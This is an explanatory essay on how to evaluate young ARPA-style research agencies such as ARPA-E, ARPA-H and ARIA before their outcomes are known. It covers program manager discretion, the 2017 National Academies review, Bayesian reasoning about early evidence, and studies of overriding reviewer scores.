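# Evaluating young ARPA-style research agencies before their outcomes are observable

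## What ARPA-style agencies are and why they are judged early

An ARPA-style agency is a public research funder modeled on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It normally does no research of its own. It hires technical experts for a few years at a time and gives each of them wide freedom to design a research program, choose the teams and stop work that disappoints. DARPA is widely credited, including in the preface to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), with funding the work that made the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft possible. Governments have copied its design for energy, health and science in general. Legislatures and budget officials tend to ask whether a copy works while it is still young, but this is hard to tell because the research takes so long to have any effect.

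### The program manager

The central figure is the program manager, whom ARPA-E and ARIA call a program director. A program is a set of projects funded toward one technical goal, and a project is a single award to one team. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described in detail how this structure works at ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA.

An ARPA-E program usually starts in a job interview, where the candidate pitches an idea and the agency takes on the person and the idea together. The new manager then spends months reading, visiting sites and talking to people, which ARPA-E calls a "deep dive". The aim is to find what the agency calls "white space", research that neither industry nor other public funders adequately support. One of the first managers spent six months consulting power-grid specialists. Another said that managers ask Energy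 Department colleagues about a draft idea and know they are on the right track "if you get blank stares". Outside experts then meet in a workshop to find performance targets that the field considers aggressive but reachable. Finally, the other program managers critique the proposal in a session of "constructive confrontation", and then the agency's director approves the program or sends it back.

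ARPA-E differs most from ordinary science funding in how it chooses projects. Reviewers' scores often decide which projects ordinary funders support. At ARPA-E, outside experts rate each full application on the likely impact of the technology (30 percent), scientific and technical merit (30 percent), the team's qualifications (30 percent) and the management plan (10 percent), and applicants may read the reviews and reply. A board, usually chaired by the manager who designed the program, then recommends a list to the director, but neither the board nor the director has to follow the reviewers' ranking. Managers told government auditors in 2012 that they also looked for a spread of approaches to the same problem, so that at least one might work. Franklin Orr, then the Department of Energy's under secretary for science and energy, argued against deferring to reviewers, saying that "normal peer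 review kills many promising ideas".

After a project is selected, the manager and the team negotiate a work plan with technical milestones and points at which the agency decides whether to continue. The usual contract is a cooperative agreement, which lets ARPA-E intervene in a project at any time and redirect it. Managers can rewrite milestones as results come in and recommend ending a project that keeps missing them, but the director holds the formal power to select and terminate projects. About a third of ARPA-E's funding goes through open calls, which allow for ideas that no manager had thought of.

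### ARPA-E, ARPA-H and ARIA

Congress authorized ARPA-E, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy, in 2007 but gave it no money until 2009, when it received $15 million in regular funds and $400 million from that year's economic stimulus. Its mission is to overcome long-term, high-risk technological barriers in energy in order to cut energy imports and emissions, raise efficiency and keep the United States ahead in energy technology. Between 2011 and 2017 it received from $180 million to $306 million a year, well short of the $1 billion its original proponents had recommended. By 2017 it had funded more than 400 projects. Of the three agencies here, only ARPA-E is old enough for anyone to compare its early signs with later results.

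ARPA-H began with $1 billion in the 2022 federal budget, according to Gallo's analysis for Congress, *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)*. It is part of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, but its director reports to the health secretary. In December 2022, Congress gave it a permanent legal basis and authorized up to $500 million a year for 2024 through 2028, though Congress must vote separately to provide the money. ARPA-H exists to produce medical technologies that neither traditional federal programs nor companies can readily deliver. Its program managers serve three-year terms that can be renewed once.

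The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was legally established in January 2023 and has no assigned field. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) describes its mission as unlocking "scientific and technological breakthroughs that benefit everyone" and reports an initial allocation of about £800 million and a staff of 53 in March 2025. By then, ARIA had approved seven programs worth £471 million. According to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, the government has since promised it at least £1 billion for 2025 to 2029.

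### Slow research, early deadlines

ARPA-E awards last about three years, but an energy technology typically takes several decades to get from discovery to wide use. ARPA-E funds work near the start of that process, around the point where a scientific finding first becomes an engineering problem. When the National Academies assessed the agency after six years of operation, they had only about three years' worth of completed projects to examine. Program managers also turn over about every three years, so the person who chose a project will usually have left long before anyone learns what came of it.

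ARIA is at an earlier stage. Its first program projects began in July 2024, eighteen months after the agency was founded, and it expects to spend the money for its first programs over three to five years. In the year to March 2025 it spent £30.7 million, of which £16.5 million went to research. An evaluator judging ARIA on its fifth anniversary, in January 2028, would therefore have at most three and a half years of program research to assess.

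From the beginning, Congress nonetheless wanted a verdict on ARPA-E. The 2005 report that proposed the agency also proposed an independent review, since nobody knew whether DARPA's methods would carry over to energy. The original law set the review at four years, and Congress later moved it to six. The version in force for the 2017 study, the U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* (2017), required the energy secretary to offer the National Academy of Sciences a contract to evaluate how well ARPA-E was achieving its goals and mission. The evaluation had to include a recommendation on whether to continue or terminate the agency. In December 2020 Congress amended the Code so that the secretary could, but did not have to, commission another evaluation within three years. The continue-or-terminate recommendation also became optional.

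The U.S. Code requires ARPA-H's director to seek an agreement with the National Academies by 29 December 2027 for an evaluation of whether the agency is meeting its statutory goals and functions. Congress set no date for the evaluation itself. The committee that reviewed ARPA-E was at work by May 2015 and published in June 2017, and a similar pace would put the ARPA-H report at around the end of 2029. Congress applied a lesson about data from the ARPA-E review by requiring ARPA-H's director to develop a framework of performance measures for the evaluation and give the Academies the data they need. Program managers must also review each project within 18 months of its award, before releasing further money, and the agency must report every year which projects it ended and why. Separately, the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviews the health department's whole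 research portfolio for duplication every four years.

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, by contrast, contains no duty to evaluate ARIA's results, though it obliges the agency to produce an annual report and audited accounts and to give ministers information on request. It expressly allows ARIA to give weight to research with a high risk of failure, and it bars ministers from dissolving the agency within ten years of the Act's passage. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors ARIA, and its *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) with the agency requires a formal DSIT review after ten years of operation. The agreement gives the date as 2032, although ten full years from January 2023 would end in 2033. DSIT may review ARIA sooner only with ARIA's consent. The agreement was due for revision by January 2026, so these terms may have changed.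 The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending for Parliament, may examine ARIA's value for money earlier without ARIA's consent.

Legal protection has not kept ARIA from being judged early. It has commissioned an independent evaluation without waiting for 2032, and its chair, Matt Clifford, asked in the second annual report whether "the green shoots of impact" were showing yet. In the United States, the study of ARPA-E came out while the Trump administration was trying to abolish the agency through the budget, as Marshall (2017) reported that day in *National Academies tout research program Trump wants to kill*.

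### What there is to measure

ARPA-E's MOSAIC program illustrates the vocabulary of evaluation. In December 2014 the agency invited proposals for solar panels that concentrate sunlight onto arrays of very small cells. The program aimed to convert sunlight into electricity 50 percent more efficiently than conventional flat panels. For one type of panel, suited to regions with strong direct sun, the National Academies list targets of efficiency above 30 percent, a production cost below $125 per square meter, a height under 2.5 centimeters and an annual performance loss below 1 percent.

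Within three years, a team with a MOSAIC award for such a panel might build a prototype, publish a paper and file for a patent. These are outputs, which a project produces early and an evaluator can count. The outcome is the change that the agency exists to bring about, in this case lower emissions and energy imports because many people use the panels. A theory of change sets out in writing the steps that are supposed to lead from outputs to outcome. Here the steps would be a working prototype, a manufacturer willing to build it, customers willing to buy it and a measurable effect on the energy system. The team could meet all four technical targets and still have no outcome, for instance if ordinary panels became so cheap in the meantime that no manufacturer was interested.

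Since the outcome is decades away, evaluators look for leading indicators, early measurements that they believe predict it. A popular one is follow-on funding, the money that a project attracts from other sources during or after its award. If an investor backs the MOSAIC team, that shows only that someone with money at stake expects the panel will succeed. Evaluators can use past projects to test whether such signs predict later success.

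A process evaluation examines whether the organization works as its designers intended, whatever its results. For MOSAIC, it would check whether the manager had found a real gap in funding, had reasons for overriding reviewers' scores, and acted when a team missed its milestones. These checks matter because an agency can have DARPA's name without DARPA's freedoms. Congress created a Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency in 2002 with a flexible mandate modeled on DARPA's. According to 2007 congressional testimony quoted by the Academies, the department kept it under close bureaucratic control and never allowed it that flexibility. This could be discovered within five years, without waiting for a technology to reach the market.

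An impact evaluation is harder because it measures the difference the agency made. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the funding, so evaluators have to estimate it. The solar team, for example, might have found the money elsewhere and built the same panel a year later. Additionality is the part of the result that would not have occurred without the funder, which here would be getting the panel a year earlier. ARPA-E tries to screen for additionality in advance by having applicants explain why other sources will not support them. Applicants have an interest in saying that nobody else will fund them, so the screen can't replace a comparison made afterward.

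In its first call, in 2009, ARPA-E received 3,700 concept papers and selected 37 projects. Teams that survive a one-in-a-hundred cut would probably do better than the rest even if the agency then gave them nothing. Evaluators call this the selection effect, and they call the help that comes from the agency's money and management the treatment effect. A simple comparison of funded teams with rejected ones mixes the two. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to give the agency more money, because a funder that only picks teams bound to succeed anyway has added little.

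### How the 2017 study was set up

The National Academies' study of ARPA-E is the fullest early review of an ARPA-style agency, and later evaluators tend to start from it. Congress mandated the study, and ARPA-E formally requested it. The Energy Department, which oversees ARPA-E, funded it with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Pradeep Khosla, chancellor of the University of California, San Diego, chaired the committee, which included innovation economists, energy engineers, investors and a program evaluator.

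The task had two parts. The operational assessment covered how ARPA-E organizes itself, selects and manages projects, and helps teams with nontechnical matters such as business planning. The technical assessment covered the agency's progress toward products that could transform the energy sector. According to the National Academies' methods appendix, the committee divided the items in its operational brief into descriptive questions (what does ARPA-E do?) and evaluative ones (is it good enough?). It planned to answer the descriptive questions with data and relied on its members' expert judgment for the evaluative ones.

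Four subgroups gathered the evidence. The first interviewed officials and attended ARPA-E events, where its members used a standard form to rate, for example, whether the program manager had a clear vision. The second wrote case studies of one whole program, a portfolio of 63 energy storage projects, and 10 individual projects. The third worked with ARPA-E's confidential records on applications and awards, and the fourth collected patents, publications and other outside data. Consultants analyzed the confidential records in anonymized form, partly in ARPA-E's offices, and the full committee saw only aggregated results.

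The committee had unusually good access, and the quantitative work on selection would have been impossible without it. The formal interviews are a weaker source. All fifteen people on the published list worked, or had worked, for the Energy Department or one of its national laboratories. Several had been ARPA-E program managers, including Ilan Gur, who later became ARIA's chief executive. Committee members talked informally with funded teams at agency events, but the list includes no rejected applicants or rival funders, who might have been the most critical of ARPA-E's methods.

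The committee did not carry out a comprehensive benefit-cost analysis or compare ARPA-E with other possible uses of federal money, and the National Academies called such an analysis "infeasible with currently available data". The committee could report no sign that the agency was failing, but Congress had asked in law for a recommendation on whether to continue or terminate ARPA-E, and such a recommendation would ordinarily depend on that comparison.

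## How much an early verdict can show

The simplest early test of an ARPA-style agency is whether it has produced a breakthrough. After five years, an agency usually won't have produced one, whether it is good or bad, so an evaluator can conclude little from this result, as a short calculation shows.

### No breakthrough by year five

Suppose that a good agency eventually gets a breakthrough from 10 percent of its programs and a poor agency from 2 percent, and that only a fifth of eventual breakthroughs are visible by year five. The agency under review has run eight programs, one more than ARIA had approved by March 2025. The evaluator's prior, or belief before seeing any results, is that the agency is as likely to be good as poor. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each program succeeds or fails independently of the others.

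For a good agency, the chance that a given program has a visible breakthrough by year five is 10 percent times one fifth, or 2 percent. For a poor agency it is 2 percent times one fifth, or 0.4 percent. The chance that none of the eight programs has one is therefore:

- Good agency: 0.98^8 = 0.8508
- Poor agency: 0.996^8 = 0.9684

So even a good agency would have nothing to show about 85 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, converts these chances into a new belief. With an even prior, the probability that the agency is good equals the good agency's chance of producing the evidence, divided by the sum of the two chances:

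0.8508 / (0.8508 + 0.9684) = 0.468

Five years without a visible breakthrough have moved the evaluator from 50 percent to about 47 percent. A visible breakthrough would be far more informative. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8508 = 0.1492 for a good agency and 1 − 0.9684 = 0.0316 for a poor one, which gives:

0.1492 / (0.1492 + 0.0316) = 0.825

If every eventual breakthrough were already visible, the chance of seeing none in eight programs would be 0.9^8 = 0.4305 for a good agency and 0.98^8 = 0.8508 for a poor one. The probability that the agency is good would then fall to 0.4305 / (0.4305 + 0.8508), or about 34 percent. Even knowing how all eight programs turned out, the evaluator could not rule out that the agency was good but unlucky.

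For each lag and number of programs, the table shows the probability that the agency is good, given an even prior and no visible breakthrough.

| Share of eventual breakthroughs visible | 8 programs | 20 programs | 40 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 47% | 42% | 34% |
| 50 percent | 42% | 30% | 16% |
| 100 percent | 34% | 15% | 3% |

An evaluator learns about as much from forty programs when a fifth of their breakthroughs have become visible as from eight programs when all of them have. With only a fifth visible, the evaluator's belief in an agency would fall to 10 percent only after about 136 programs without a visible breakthrough, and no young agency runs that many.

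Counting projects instead of programs helps less than it seems to, because projects in one program tend to fail together. If conventional solar panels become very cheap, for example, every team in ARPA-E's MOSAIC program has to compete with them.

The evaluator also has to guess how long results will take, which is hard even with good data. The National Academies looked at how much performance information storage technologies offered for their price between 1910 and 2010. By around 1970, magnetic disks had passed magnetic tape and seemed about to overtake printed paper, but they then made only modest gains for 15 years. Tape also seemed to have leveled off by the mid-1980s. An evaluator in 1985 could easily have written off both, along with punch cards. Disks and tape overtook paper by the mid-1990s, after more than 40 years of development, while punch cards never did.

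### Skewed returns

The calculation counts all breakthroughs equally, but a few are worth far more than the rest. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight data sets on returns from inventions and innovations by private firms and universities. The top 10 percent of each sample accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of its total return.

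Imagine ten projects that together return $100 million, an average of $10 million each. On those figures, the best project would return between $48 million and $93 million, and the other nine would average between $0.8 million and $5.8 million. An evaluator who picked one project at random would therefore usually see a return well below the average and learn almost nothing about the portfolio's total.

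Larger samples have the same weakness. ARPA-E had funded about 500 projects by October 2016. If five of those eventually produce most of the value, a random sample of ten projects would miss all five about 90 percent of the time.

Scherer and Harhoff concluded that many economic failures should not count against a technology program and that evaluators should concentrate on the few big successes. They also found that returns are too skewed for luck to average out, even across a large portfolio. Two equally well-run agencies could therefore end up with very different totals, and one spectacular success doesn't prove that an agency chose well. A high failure rate isn't evidence of healthy risk-taking either, since a poor agency would also have one.

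The National Academies committee that studied ARPA-E in 2017 reasoned in much the same way. It told policymakers to expect that many projects, and even whole programs, might produce nothing tangible, while a few highly successful projects could still give the portfolio a positive return. Louis Schick, an investor on the committee, thought that ARPA-E had lost sight of this. According to Ambrose (2017), in *National Academies Report Affirms ARPA-E's Early Progress*, he described "enormous pressure" for every project to be transformational and said that this pressure overly narrowed what the agency could fund. He wanted ARPA-E to aim for a transformational portfolio instead.

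### The "not failing" verdict

When the committee reported, no ARPA-E project had yet transformed the energy sector, but the committee did not hold this against the agency. It said that, as is common in research management, an assessment made before outcomes are evident can support strong conclusions only if the organization is in an extreme situation, such as doing very badly. It saw no such situation at ARPA-E, and the National Academies concluded that the agency "is not failing and is not in need of reform".

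The committee needed evidence other than outcomes to reach this verdict. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, had warned it that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency seeking transformational innovation. The committee relied mainly on how ARPA-E was organized, whether its staff followed practices that researchers associate with innovation, and what its projects had produced so far. Schick told Marshall that the right "ingredients" were in place. But the committee acknowledged that ARPA-E could fail even with ingredients such as empowered program directors and active project management, or succeed without them.

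The National Academies' summary and methods appendix set no threshold for failure, so readers have to infer what the study could have detected. It could certainly have detected an agency that had DARPA's name but not its freedoms. The consultants had ARPA-E's records of review scores, selections and milestone changes, which would have shown whether program directors simply followed the reviewers' ranking or never altered a project. The records would also have shown whether projects the directors chose at their own discretion were doing clearly worse than those the reviewers ranked highest.

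The study could also have detected an agency whose projects produced almost nothing. The consultants defined a "minimum standard" that a project met if it had at least one publication, one patent application or one sign of market interest, such as private funding or a new company. If most completed projects had missed this standard, the committee would have had strong evidence of failure. But one publication was enough to meet it, so doing so was weak evidence that a project mattered.

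A mediocre agency would have been much harder to detect. Its managers might be capable and busy, and its teams might publish and patent at a normal rate, without any program leading to something important. The study was also poorly suited to identifying projects that companies would have paid for anyway, even though the Trump administration's stated concern was overlap with private research. The committee acknowledged that some ARPA-E projects clearly overlapped with work that others supported. It judged that ARPA-E had been a "key accelerator" in some of those cases, but it based this largely on its review of programs and selected projects.

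The case studies were unlikely to reveal failures. According to the National Academies, committee members interviewed the funded researchers by telephone for 30 to 60 minutes, and the researchers then reviewed and approved the write-ups. The committee cautioned that the cases might not be representative. The formal interviews were no more likely to reveal failures, since they were all with current or former insiders.

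The committee reported that some awardees found ARPA-E's commercialization advice unhelpful, that projects risked losing attention when a program director left, and that there was little evidence the research communities the agency convened would survive without its money. Its willingness to report these faults makes its verdict more credible as a statement that nothing was badly wrong.

The verdict is still weak evidence that ARPA-E was good. Suppose that a good agency would pass such a review 95 percent of the time and a poor one 80 percent. If the prior probability that the agency is good were 50 percent, a pass would raise it to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent, whereas a fail would cut it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 percent. In this sense, the committee was right that only an extreme case supports a strong early conclusion. But by the same logic, it had no basis for stating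 confidently that ARPA-E was "not in need of reform", which also seems inconsistent with its own 14 recommendations.

### Whether early evaluation does harm

The National Academies committee also warned that pressure to show short-term success would pose a "significant risk" to ARPA-E's chances of achieving its mission. It based this concern partly on work by the economist Gustavo Manso, who distinguished exploitation, which improves a known technology step by step, from exploration, which looks for an entirely new one. Short-term rewards and strict termination for failure can motivate exploitation effectively. Exploration involves wasted effort and many early failures, so it needs tolerance of failure and a long horizon. A manager who expects to lose the budget unless something works by year five has good reason to choose projects that will work by then.

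Such pressure would also make early breakthroughs less reliable evidence. In the worked example, a visible breakthrough raised the probability that the agency was good to 82.5 percent because good agencies had five times as many breakthroughs per program and both kinds of agency had the same lag. Suppose instead that the poor agency picks only quick projects, so that all its breakthroughs are visible by year five. Its chance of a visible breakthrough per program is then 2 percent, the same as the good agency's (one fifth of 10 percent), and an evaluator who counted early breakthroughs could no longer tell the two agencies apart.

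The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and on research about other organizations. The committee cited no ARPA-E program that early evaluation had damaged. The distortion Schick described came from the agency's own demand that every project be transformational, so a measure need not be short-term to do harm.

A serious reply is that a funder is not accountable if nothing can show that it has failed. If failed projects are a normal result of taking risks and missing breakthroughs only mean that it is too early to judge, managers can explain away any result. There is also no obvious point at which they would have to stop, since the committee thought it would take a decade or more to know whether a technology was transformational.

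ARPA-E addresses the accountability problem with milestones. In the agency's 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) described "strict technical and commercialization milestones" that let ARPA-E move money rapidly to the most promising technologies. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the U.S. Code title that contains ARPA-E's law, requires the director to assess programs through technical milestones and to terminate those that are not achieving their goals. Milestones are a weaker check on the agency than on its research teams, because the agency's own program directors negotiate them and can rewrite them.

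The committee wanted ARPA-E to measure more and objected only to pressure for quick results. But it also argued that the agency was best placed to decide what to measure and that Congress should not prescribe a method. This protects ARPA-E's flexibility but lets it choose the measures by which others will judge it. An agency could address both concerns by designing its own measures and publishing them before the results come in, with a date and a failing score for each. Evaluators could then fail it at year five if it had never stopped a weak project, and at year fifteen if it had never changed an industry, without requiring a breakthrough in between.

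Nicolas Loris of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Marshall that even long-term success would not validate ARPA-E, because a $6 trillion energy market gave private investors enough reason to fund new technology. Answering this objection would require evidence about whether they would have funded the same work without ARPA-E.

### Decisions an early verdict can serve

Weak early evidence matters more for some decisions than for others, and deciding to continue an agency requires the least evidence. In the worked example, an agency with an even chance of being good or poor would produce an average of 0.48 breakthroughs from its next eight programs, which is half of the good agency's 0.8 plus half of the poor agency's 0.16. After five years with no visible breakthrough, that average falls only to about 0.46. If the agency was worth funding at the start, it almost certainly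 still is, unless the original decision was very close or the money now has a better use.

Closing an agency early could be sensible if a process evaluation found that program managers had no real freedom and that the parent department would not grant it, or if there were strong evidence that the agency mostly paid for work that others would have funded. A lack of breakthroughs would not be enough to justify closing it early.

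An early review is most useful for identifying faults to repair, because many are visible long before outcomes are. The 2017 committee found that some awardees might have eight to ten direct interactions with ARPA-E a year, and it recommended lighter quarterly reporting. The National Academies (2026) asked a second committee to check, among other things, what ARPA-E had changed in response to the first review. Lowry (2026), announcing the results for the Academies in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, reported the committee's finding that hiring had shifted toward late-career people and those from national laboratories and away from people with purely industrial careers. The committee recommended a hiring strategy covering a wider range of expertise and career stages. An evaluator can notice such a shift within five years, but it will take longer to learn whether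 it makes the research worse.

Changing an agency's size is harder to justify because it requires estimating what an extra dollar would achieve there compared with elsewhere. Pradeep Khosla, who chaired the 2017 committee, declined to say how much ARPA-E should receive because the question was outside the committee's mandate, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* (2017). The 2026 committee did recommend an increase, but only for SCALEUP, which helps earlier awardees bring their technologies closer to market. It wanted the program's annual funding to rise from about $40 million to $120 million because companies at that stage had few other sources of money. An evaluator can document such a funding gap without knowing the return on the whole agency. Grist reported that the administration had meanwhile asked Congress to shrink ARPA-E by almost half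 and defended the cut as fiscal discipline.

Starting to collect data is the one decision that cannot wait for better evidence. The 2017 committee urged ARPA-E to link each project's records to its program's goals, document what had not worked, and follow research teams for at least ten years after their funding ended. The National Academies warned that delay would make it harder, and perhaps impossible, to assess the agency's impact in time to act on the findings. ARPA-E had funded more than 1,700 projects by 2026 (Hiar, 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*), but the second committee still had to ask for better measurement of their broader impacts and of the lessons from projects that missed their milestones.

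A new agency should also keep records of the applicants it rejects, because later evaluators will need them for comparison. It should settle early who may use its data. Since 2018, the U.S. Code has exempted ARPA-E awardees' commercialization plans, outside investments and licensing revenue from public disclosure. An independent evaluator therefore can't obtain them through a freedom-of-information request and depends on the agency for access.

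## Reviewing how program managers choose, steer and stop projects

An evaluator with access to an agency's records can begin a process evaluation in the first year, because managers start making decisions long before their projects produce results. The evaluator needs to check whether managers make the decisions that Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues assign to them in the ARPA model, from designing a program to managing its projects.

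### Records and interviews

In the first year, most of the decisions to examine concern hiring and program design. The evaluator should ask for every program pitch, including those the agency's director rejected, along with the objections colleagues raised. Nearly everyone the National Academies consulted about ARPA-E mentioned its custom of "constructive confrontation", and several former managers said that the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it. But colleagues may all have learned the same flattering description of their workplace, so a count of the pitches the director sent back would be stronger evidence that pitches were challenged.

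Once the first call for proposals closes, the evaluator needs every application, each reviewer's scores and comments, the applicants' replies, the manager's recommendation and the director's decision. When projects are running, the evaluator also needs the original milestones, every later change and the reason for it, progress ratings, budgets, schedules and the dates when one manager replaced another.

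ARPA-E kept most of these records, but its database listed only the milestones that staff created or deleted, and staff sometimes changed a target without the change being recorded there. They also did not systematically record why they changed milestones, so the committee's consultants could not tell whether a team had learned something or its manager had excused it from meeting a milestone. A new agency could easily fix this by requiring staff to write a sentence explaining each change.

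Evaluators can use interviews to fill gaps in the records. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) drew on interviews with nine current and former ARPA-E technical staff. Several managers said they ignored reviewers' scores and read the comments instead. Staff also described discounting reviewers who were far from the field or who marked everyone harshly.

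The evaluator should also talk to people with less reason to praise the agency, such as managers who left early, applicants who lost despite high scores and teams whose projects the agency ended. Staff in neighboring offices are also worth interviewing. The Energy Department's renewable energy office had copied many of ARPA-E's practices, but a representative of its fossil energy office told the National Academies that coordination with ARPA-E had been "poor and partial". The representative also answered "no" when asked whether the rest of the department could or should adopt any of ARPA-E's operations.

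Program managers have no real freedom, whatever the formal rules, if the director or parent department regularly overturns their recommendations or if projects end before their contracts can be changed. ARPA-E staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the director followed the manager's recommendation in the vast majority of cases. That is encouraging, but managers can learn to recommend only what their director will accept, so the evaluator should ask them which projects they wanted to fund but never proposed.

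### Choosing against the reviewers' scores

ARPA-E's project selection is unusually easy to study because the agency collects outside reviews that its program managers can ignore. DARPA does not use peer review, so nobody can compare its choices with reviewers' rankings. Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's confidential records to work out which projects the agency would have funded if it had chosen by review score alone.

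Their analysis began as consulting work for the 2017 National Academies study, and the committee relied on a 2016 version of it, so the two publications do not independently confirm each other. Kearney also discloses that he is an investor at a venture firm that supports some companies funded by ARPA-E.

The data cover 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015 to programs with a specific technical goal. Goldstein and Kearney left out the open calls because several managers chose those projects together. On average, three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on ARPA-E's four criteria, and the researchers combined the scores using each program's published weights. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the proposals.

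Goldstein and Kearney built the alternative portfolio by ranking each program's proposals by average score and setting a cutoff at the number ARPA-E had selected. For example, ARPA-E selected nine of the 74 proposals to BEEST, its program for electric-vehicle batteries, so the alternative portfolio for BEEST contains the nine with the highest average scores. They call a project "promoted" if ARPA-E funded it despite a score below the cutoff. They repeated the exercise with each proposal's lowest score, which favors proposals without detractors, and with its highest score, which favors proposals with a champion.

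Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted by average score, 52 percent by lowest score and 47 percent by highest score. The figure would have been zero if managers had followed the scores exactly, and about 69 percent, the share of full proposals that ARPA-E turned down, if they had ignored them. Managers clearly used their discretion to depart from the scores, but they did not disregard the reviewers. An extra point of average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking. Using the earlier version of the analysis, the National Academies put the promoted share at 49 percent overall and between about 30 and 91 percent in individual programs.

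Not every promoted project was a bold choice, because review scores are noisy. Reviewers' scores for the same proposal typically had a standard deviation of about 0.74 points, so the average of three scores has a standard error of roughly 0.74/√3, or 0.43 points. That is about as large as the gap between the average scores of selected applications (3.7) and rejected ones (3.3) reported by the National Academies. A second panel would have ranked many proposals differently and placed some promoted projects above the cutoff.

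Goldstein and Kearney also found that ARPA-E's managers tended to prefer proposals that divided the reviewers. For example, they were more likely to fund a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 than one with scores of 3, 3 and 3, although both average 3. Among proposals with the same average, each extra point of standard deviation was associated with a chance of selection 14 percentage points higher. This result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. A related finding was more robust. A high top score helped a proposal, while a low bottom score did not detectably hurt it.

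The scores for impact and technical merit predicted selection. The scores for qualifications and management usually made up 40 percent of the total but predicted little or nothing. The researchers also tested 15 words from the reviewers' comments, including "novel", "risky" and "unproven". Only "creative" predicted selection once they accounted for the average score. The word appeared in just 2 percent of reviews, and testing 15 words can produce a chance result, so this is at most a hint of what managers prefer.

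These are correlations, and a taste for risk is not the only possible explanation. Managers also want a spread of approaches, so a manager with four excellent proposals for the same kind of battery might reject two of them and fund a lower-scoring proposal for a different approach. Individual reviewers could not have anticipated this because each saw only a few proposals.

The study also starts after the stage at which most applicants dropped out. ARPA-E received 10,227 short concept papers by the end of 2015 and encouraged only 19 percent of applicants to submit a full application.

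### What equal performance proves

If managers were choosing badly, promoted projects might produce less than projects that reviewers scored highly. Goldstein and Kearney checked for this by comparing the two groups among the 165 finished projects, adjusting for the program, the type of organization and the initial budget. Of the 165 projects, 45 percent had led to a publication, 42 percent to a patent application and 32 percent to a sign of market interest.

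| Early output | Difference for projects promoted by average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | −5.5 points | 7.6 |
| At least one patent application | +2.6 points | 11.6 |
| Sign of market interest | +3.1 points | 8.5 |
| Any of the three | +4.2 points | 7.1 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Across 15 comparisons, Goldstein and Kearney found two exceptions, both among projects promoted despite a low minimum score. Those projects were 14 percentage points less likely to have a patent application and 11 points less likely to have any output. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 15 comparisons at the loosest significance threshold they used, but a very hostile reviewer may also sometimes see a real flaw.

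The researchers describe the two groups as performing equally well, but a sample of 165 projects can rule out only a large difference. Given the standard error, promoted projects could have been anywhere from about 20 percentage points less likely to about 25 points more likely to produce a patent application.

A bigger problem is that nobody observed what the rejected proposals would have produced. Suppose that 55 projects in a portfolio of 100 are promoted, and that 75 percent of both promoted and high-scoring projects produce an output. Promoting the 55 kept out 55 other high-scoring proposals. If 75 percent of those would have produced an output, the managers' discretion made no difference. If 90 percent would have, discretion lost the agency about eight productive projects, and if 60 percent would have, it gained about eight. Goldstein and Kearney would have found equal performance in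 all three cases. Distinguishing them would require a comparison with rejected applicants.

Equal performance also does not prove that the reviewers' scores were worthless. A manager probably funds a low-scoring proposal only when something else about it is impressive, such as a convincing reply to the reviewers, which the researchers' data did not capture. Such strengths could have made up for weaknesses that the reviewers correctly identified.

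The result is evidence against the suspicion that managers used their freedom to fund friends or obviously weak projects. If half of the portfolio had been such projects, a large gap in output would probably have appeared. But the result cannot test the main argument for discretion, that managers can find rare and very valuable ideas a committee would reject. Promoted projects might fail more often and also include the biggest successes, even if their average early output looked ordinary.

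The National Academies committee claimed more than its data supported when it cited "strong and consistent evidence" that ARPA-E's choices could yield results at least as good as a process with less discretion would. It had no results from projects chosen with less discretion, and it acknowledged in the same chapter that it had too few completed projects for a regression analysis of the promoted ones.

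The outside research that the committee cited is mixed. In a randomized experiment, Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which supports letting managers overrule evaluators. But Li and Agha found that among medical research grants the National Institutes of Health had funded, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. Hoffman and colleagues found that employees whom managers hired despite low test scores had lower retention rates than those with higher scores.

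### Changing a project

The history of the battery company 24M shows how much a program manager can change. According to the National Academies, its founder, Yet-Ming Chiang, applied to ARPA-E's first open call in 2009, and the agency turned him down after generally negative reviews. David Danielson, an ARPA-E program manager, suggested that he apply again, to the agency's BEEST program. By then ARPA-E allowed applicants to respond to their reviewers, and this time it gave 24M about $6 million. Within three months, the team decided that a battery with thick, stationary electrodes was more promising than the flowing slurry design it had proposed. ARPA-E renegotiated the milestones, and 24M later raised $50 million from investors.

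Supporters of the ARPA model would see this as the model working as intended. A skeptic reading the same records would see a manager who guided a rejected applicant into another program and then excused the team from its original goals. Reasons recorded at the time would help an evaluator decide between these readings, especially when a whole program changes course, as ARIA's Safeguarded AI program has.

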